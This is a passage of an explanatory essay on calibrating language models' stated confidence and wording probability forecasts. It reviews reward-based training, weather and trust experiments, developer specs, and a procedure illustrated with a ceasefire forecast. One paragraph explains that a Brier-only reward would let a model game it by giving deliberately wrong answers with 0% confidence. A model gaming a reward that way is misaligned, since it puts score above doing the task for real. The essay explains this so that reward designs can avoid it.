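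The same approach could work for the analysts' 70%. Because the intended probability is known, nobody would have to wait six months to learn whether the ceasefire held. The reward could be −(*q* − 0.7)², where *q* is a reader's estimate of the intended probability, averaged over real readers. Another question could test whether those readers understood the range from 55% to 80%.

### Stated confidence and correct answers

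Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a numerical confidence. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores that confidence, so Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

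*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With the Brier penalty, the model scores highest on average by stating 70%. It also still scores higher by choosing its best answer, since an answer with only a 20% chance of being right scores at most 0.04 on average.

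The reward for a right answer is necessary because the Brier penalty alone would encourage deliberate mistakes. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty, whereas stating 70% confidence in an answer with a 70% chance of being right would bring an average penalty of 0.21. A logarithmic penalty can create the same problem even with the reward for right answers. If a model states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right, its average reward of 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.69 leaves −0.19, which is worse than the zero it could get from a deliberate mistake.

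Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining information from different paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
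| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other six sets, the error was much lower than with the right-or-wrong reward but still large. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on similar questions only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward.

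This method teaches the model to produce an accurate number. Something else still has to ensure that the sentence around the number conveys it.

### Starting habits and CalibSFT

A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes tries the behaviour the reward favours. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) reported that three reasoning models almost always stated high confidence before they were trained with rewards. They stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence was high even when the answers were wrong.

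Wang and colleagues show mathematically why this habit can persist. The strength with which training adjusts a confidence value is proportional to

π(*u* − *J*),

where π is the probability that the model states that value, *u* is its average reward and *J* is the average reward over all the values the model states. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 40%. If it states 40% once in ten attempts, training pushes it towards that value about 90 times as strongly as if it states 40% once in a thousand attempts.

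When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier-based reward, the model's calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before the researchers introduce the reward. They generate 50 answers to each question and score each answer 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 60%, so right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model also learns to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

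Initially, 61% of the target confidences were exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers chose equal numbers of examples for each value to give the model practice across the whole range. They trained it to state the target confidence after both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right.

In tests with five confidence-training methods on 16 sets of questions, CalibSFT improved calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy remained similar. The problem it addresses may be worse in some models than in others. In Damani's experiment, training with the Brier penalty did improve the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because that model had previously learned only to predict text.

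### Accuracy, new subjects and human tests

| Method | Effect on accuracy | New subjects | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points for OLMo2 13B | Scored 0.74 to 0.77 on two other question sets | No reader test |
| MetaFaith | Little change | Improved scores across ten varied question sets | Judges chose the answers they preferred |
| Linguistic calibration | Similar or higher | Error rose from 11 points on trivia to 34 on biomedical questions | Selected readers gave their confidence in answers |
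| Brier-based reward | Within 1 point on the kinds of questions used in training | Error of 21 to 25 points, depending on the training subject | Not part of the main comparison |
| CalibSFT | Similar | Improved calibration in mathematics and general reasoning | Not part of the main comparison |

The errors reported for linguistic calibration on new subjects come from a simulated reader. They are larger than on trivia but much smaller than those of the model that stated no confidence, which had an error of 62 points on the biomedical questions. In biographies, which Band's model had not been trained to write, its claims had an average error of 27 points, compared with 60 for the model trained only to be correct.

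An extra training stage can also reduce accuracy on new subjects. In a variant of Damani's mathematics experiment, the model was first trained on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This stage improved its calibration on other subjects but lowered its accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

MetaFaith is the easiest method to apply to a commercial model because it needs no access to the model's internal settings. But its prompt gives the model no new evidence about its accuracy, so it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Training against correct answers can address such errors, but it needs questions with checkable answers.

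### Training on forecasting questions

Researchers have begun to train models on questions about future events, where even a well-informed forecaster should often be far from certain. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that used Brier scores and other measures as rewards for forecasts. The paper's own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, uses a small language model to adjust another model's forecast and estimate how uncertain that probability is.

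The dataset contains 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Polymarket, a prediction market. The calibrator takes a question and an initial forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's average is the revised forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

Outcomes alone provide little information about that spread. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. Whether the event happens or not, both receive the same score for their 60% forecast. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the range of human forecasts on Metaculus and the variation in Polymarket prices over time.

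The Metaculus data show how much forecasters disagree, which is closer to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the range of reasonable opinion. Changes in a Polymarket price can reflect new information, so they are closer to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness. Neither is a perfect guide; for example, forecasters may agree because they have all read the same poor report.

The calibrator generally gave more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts than standard correction methods and models trained specifically for forecasting. Its spread also predicted forecast errors more reliably than the confidence language models stated in words. The improvement carried over to questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

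For the ceasefire, such a system could supply both the 70% and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A language model would still have to put that uncertainty into words, and the models that Cerda-Mardini's team tested did this poorly.

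## How to write the forecast sentence

A model given a finished forecast only has to put someone else's numbers into prose accurately, not assess its own confidence. No published experiment appears to have tested a complete procedure for this, though several support individual steps. How much a badly worded sentence matters depends on how the reader will use the probability.

### Numbers and decisions

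Suppose a storm would do 100 units of damage to a café terrace, and boarding it up costs 20 and prevents all of the damage. Boarding up costs 20 whatever the weather. Waiting costs 100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the storm. Protection therefore pays when

100*p* > 20, or *p* > 20%.

Protection is worthwhile when the probability of the storm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. At 30%, waiting costs 30 on average, so the owner should board up. A report that calls this storm "unlikely" is correct on the American intelligence scale, where the word covers 20% to 45%. But an owner who takes it to mean 15% will expect to lose only 15 by waiting, and will leave the terrace open.

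Her misreading adds 0.0225 to her expected Brier score and 10 to her expected costs. If she had taken the report to mean 60%, her expected score would have risen by 0.09 but her expected costs would not have changed, because boarding up was the right choice anyway. A misreading changes a reader's decision only when it moves her estimate across the threshold at which she would act, and the writer seldom knows that threshold. A neighbour whose protection costs 40 should do nothing about the same storm. Writing "30%" instead of "unlikely" lets both of them compare the probability with their own thresholds.

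In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, LeClerc (2014) tested decisions of this kind. In the first of three experiments, 304 students ran an imaginary road-maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six (16.7%). Students earned a real dollar for every $1,000 they saved compared with salting every night.

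Everyone saw a temperature forecast. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a percentage chance of freezing, the same chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100, or advice from a computer system that applied the one-in-six threshold. The forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average on half of the nights and by 6.5°F on the other half. These are the results for students who got the more accurate forecasts first:

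| Added to the temperature | Expected loss per night, compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) | Salted needlessly, 10–16% chance | Failed to salt, 17–23% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Both groups given a probability made better decisions than the group given only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Advice made no significant difference. When the forecasts became less accurate, students given a probability salted more often on nights when salting was right, while the others salted less often.

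The last column shows where the percentage failed. A 20% chance of freezing justified salting, but students evidently thought it was too low to act on. Of the 155 students who saw a probability, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. The few who reported a probability cut-off gave an average of 31% in one group and 27 days out of 100 in the other. The benefit also depended on which forecasts students saw first, because those who started with the less accurate ones did about equally well with every format.

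In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the advice, either by giving the arithmetic behind the threshold or by describing why following the advice pays in the long run. Neither explanation reduced expected losses or raised trust. But these students never saw a probability, so they could not apply the rule. The third experiment combined advice with a probability. The expected cost per night was $1,034 when the probability was given as a percentage, $1,054 when it was given as days out of 100, and $1,121 with a temperature alone. No group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment cannot show that the advice added anything.

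The first experiment is good evidence for stating the probability. But nobody in the three experiments read that freezing was "unlikely", so the results do not show that a number works better than a word.

### Whether a range costs trust

Writers may leave out a range because they fear it will make readers trust the forecast less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five British experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official estimate of unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

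| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it. Across the four online experiments, trust in the number fell by 0.15 standard deviations with the range and by 0.55 with the sentence. The range barely changed trust in the source.

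The third experiment tested seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall of 116,000 in unemployment. Giving a range of 17,000 to 215,000 beside the estimate did not significantly reduce trust, even though the range is very wide, but giving the range without the estimate did. Calling the figure "an estimated 116,000" did not significantly reduce trust, but it also failed to tell readers that the figure was uncertain.

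The researchers then repeated the test with migration figures and a national sample. People's views on migration affected how much they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the range. Finally, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% on its own, as an estimate, or as an estimate "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the rate seem a little less certain and had no measurable effect on trust.

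These results do not show that numbers are safer than words in general, because the sentence didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, and readers may have disliked that vagueness. All the figures also described the past or present, and van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. A small loss of trust isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who learns that a figure is rough has reason to rely on it less.

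### The procedure

A model that receives a probability can turn it into prose in seven steps.

1. Name the event, the place and the period. Juanchich and Sirota's rain studies support naming the place. For political forecasts the step is only reasonable, though the Polymarket disputes show how much can depend on a definition.

2. State the number as precisely as the evidence supports. LeClerc's first experiment supports including the probability, but how far to round it is a matter of judgment. Rounding 68.4% to 70% adds less than 0.0003 to the expected Brier score, and analysts with a range 25 points wide could hardly defend the decimal. Friedman's tournament data show that rounding as coarsely as probability words do loses real information, so the nearest five points is a sensible default away from 0% and 100%.

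3. Add a word if readers will need it, and say which scale it comes from. Experiments support putting a numerical range beside a word. They give little reason to put a word beside a range, which did equally well alone in Mandel and Irwin's test.

4. Give the range and the reason for doubt in a separate sentence. The work of van der Bles and colleagues supports a range beside a central estimate, at least as far as trust is concerned. The separate sentence comes from American intelligence practice and is only reasonable.

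5. Mention the other outcome and its probability. Joslyn's rain experiment supports this when there are two outcomes. When there are more, it is reasonable to include any that would call for different preparations, however improbable.

6. Express each doubt once. "It seems the ceasefire may well hold, though this is uncertain" has three expressions of doubt, and a reader can't tell whether they all refer to the same 30% chance of failure. Experiments show that a single vague hedge can put readers off, but they did not test several hedges around a number, so this step is only reasonable. If the forecast is someone else's, the model should also avoid "I am 70% sure". Dhami and Mandel note that people tend to use the first person for their own confidence and "there is a 70% chance" for uncertainty in the world.

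7. Ask a fresh reader or model to recover the number from the text, and compare it with the original. The evidence for this step is indirect.

### The recovery check

The fresh reader must not have seen the forecast. The questions should ask what event is predicted, by when, with what probability and range, and what else could happen. The reader must be allowed to answer "I can't tell from the text", because a forced guess could hide an omission.

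Writers need a check like this because they judge their own clarity poorly. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which people's sense of whether they had communicated successfully was unrelated to whether they had. This is a good reason not to rely on the writer's opinion, although it does not prove that the check works. A model's opinion of its own sentence deserves no more trust than a writer's.

Several readers are better than one, but their answers should be examined individually because an average can hide errors. If five people read a 70% forecast as 50%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 90%, the average is correct even though two of them are off by 20 percentage points.

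A second model can check every sentence cheaply, and it should catch a missing deadline or a paragraph that contradicts its own figure. It is a weaker test of how people will respond, because it can copy "70%" from the text even if the surrounding explanation would lead a person to believe 85%. It may also share the first model's interpretation of "likely". Using a checker from another developer reduces that risk, but important or frequently used wording still needs human readers.

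### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both call for honesty about uncertainty. However, their principles do not determine how to word a probability.

The current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, defines honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) listed "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit the harm from errors, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October revision removed much of the detailed style guidance.

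Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. An outside guide with the same title summarises the honesty standards as truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of epistemic cowardice (giving vague answers to avoid controversy). A model that obscured a clear 70% with hedges to avoid being wrong would arguably violate that last standard.

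A model could satisfy a duty to be truthful about uncertainty by writing "likely", "70%" or "70%, with a reasonable range of 55% to 80%". A calibration requirement would not determine which wording to use, because a model's forecasts can be calibrated even when its readers disagree about what "likely" means. The principles also mainly concern the model's own knowledge, whereas here the model is reporting the analysts' forecast.

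That leaves the choice to the model's judgment, which appears to be deliberate in OpenAI's case. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Examples could guide that judgment, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but an overall compliance score would not show whether a model can word a 70% forecast faithfully.

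OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct them within its limits. A weather service or newsroom could therefore put the seven steps into its standing instructions for the model without waiting for the developers.

### Hard cases

Writers often choose words over numbers because some readers struggle with numbers, but this is not a strong reason. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical estimates benefit a broad range of users, with or without higher education. A writer can add "about 7 in 10" for anyone who finds percentages awkward. LeClerc's students did about as well with frequencies as with percentages, though results from university students are weak evidence about people with low numeracy. For a ceasefire, "7 out of 10 situations like this" also leaves unclear which situations are meant.

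People both overestimate and underestimate very small probabilities. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people overestimated a drug risk of about 2 in 100 when they read it in words alone, compared with when they also read a precise number. But LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk. It is reasonable to keep the first significant digit and use the same denominator throughout, as in "4 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000", so that readers can compare risks. "Less than 1%" may hide a difference that affects a decision. If protection costs 20 and prevents a loss of 10,000, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.2%, so a reader should buy it at 0.4% but not at 0.1%.

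The period a probability covers matters as much as the number. Someone buying a house needs to know the chance of a flood over 30 years. If the chance is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

In speech, listeners can't see brackets or go back to a number they missed, and "thirteen" sounds much like "thirty". A voice assistant should name the event before the number and save the range for a second sentence. It should also give the chance of the other outcome, which helps listeners catch mistakes. Someone who mishears "thirty" as "thirteen" and then hears "a seventy percent chance of no rain" may notice that the figures don't add up to 100. This advice is based on reasoning and hasn't been tested.

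Users who ask for a yes or no may want either a forecast or advice. "Will the ceasefire hold?" asks for a forecast, and a good short answer is "Probably, with a 70% chance of lasting six months." A bare "yes" would hide the 30% chance of failure. If the answer must be one word, "probably" is better than "yes."

Someone who asks "Should I board up the terrace?" wants advice, which depends on the costs. If the model has them, it can answer, "Yes. There is a 30% chance of the storm, and boarding up costs only a fifth of the damage it would prevent." If not, it can say that boarding up is worthwhile if it costs less than 30% of the damage it would prevent. LeClerc's results support giving the probability along with the advice, since advice alone did little.

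### The ceasefire forecast, badly and well

A fluent model might write up the analysts' forecast like this:

"The ceasefire seems likely to hold because both governments are exhausted and have strong reasons to avoid further fighting. The situation could still change, but the region appears to be moving toward peace."

The paragraph has no number, deadline or definition. "Seems", "likely" and "could" all weaken the same claim, yet the paragraph gives only reasons for optimism. "The situation remains fluid" might refer to thin evidence or to the ordinary chance that a ceasefire fails. By the end, the forecast is about peace, which is a different event.

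A better version needs details that the analysts should have supplied. Suppose the two governments signed on 1 March, and the analysts will count the ceasefire as broken if international monitors confirm a deadly attack by either army. The model could then write:

"The analysts think there is a 70% chance that the ceasefire will hold until 1 September. That leaves a 30% chance that it will collapse, meaning that monitors confirm a deadly attack by either army before then. The analysts think any estimate from 55% to 80% for the ceasefire holding would be reasonable, because most of their reporting comes from one side."

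An aid agency could use this version to decide whether to spend 20 on evacuation plans that would prevent a loss of 100 if fighting resumed. At a 30% chance of collapse, the plans are worth the money. Even at 20%, the low end of the range, the agency breaks even. The first version called a collapse "unlikely", the correct American term for every figure in that range, and might well have led the agency to do nothing.
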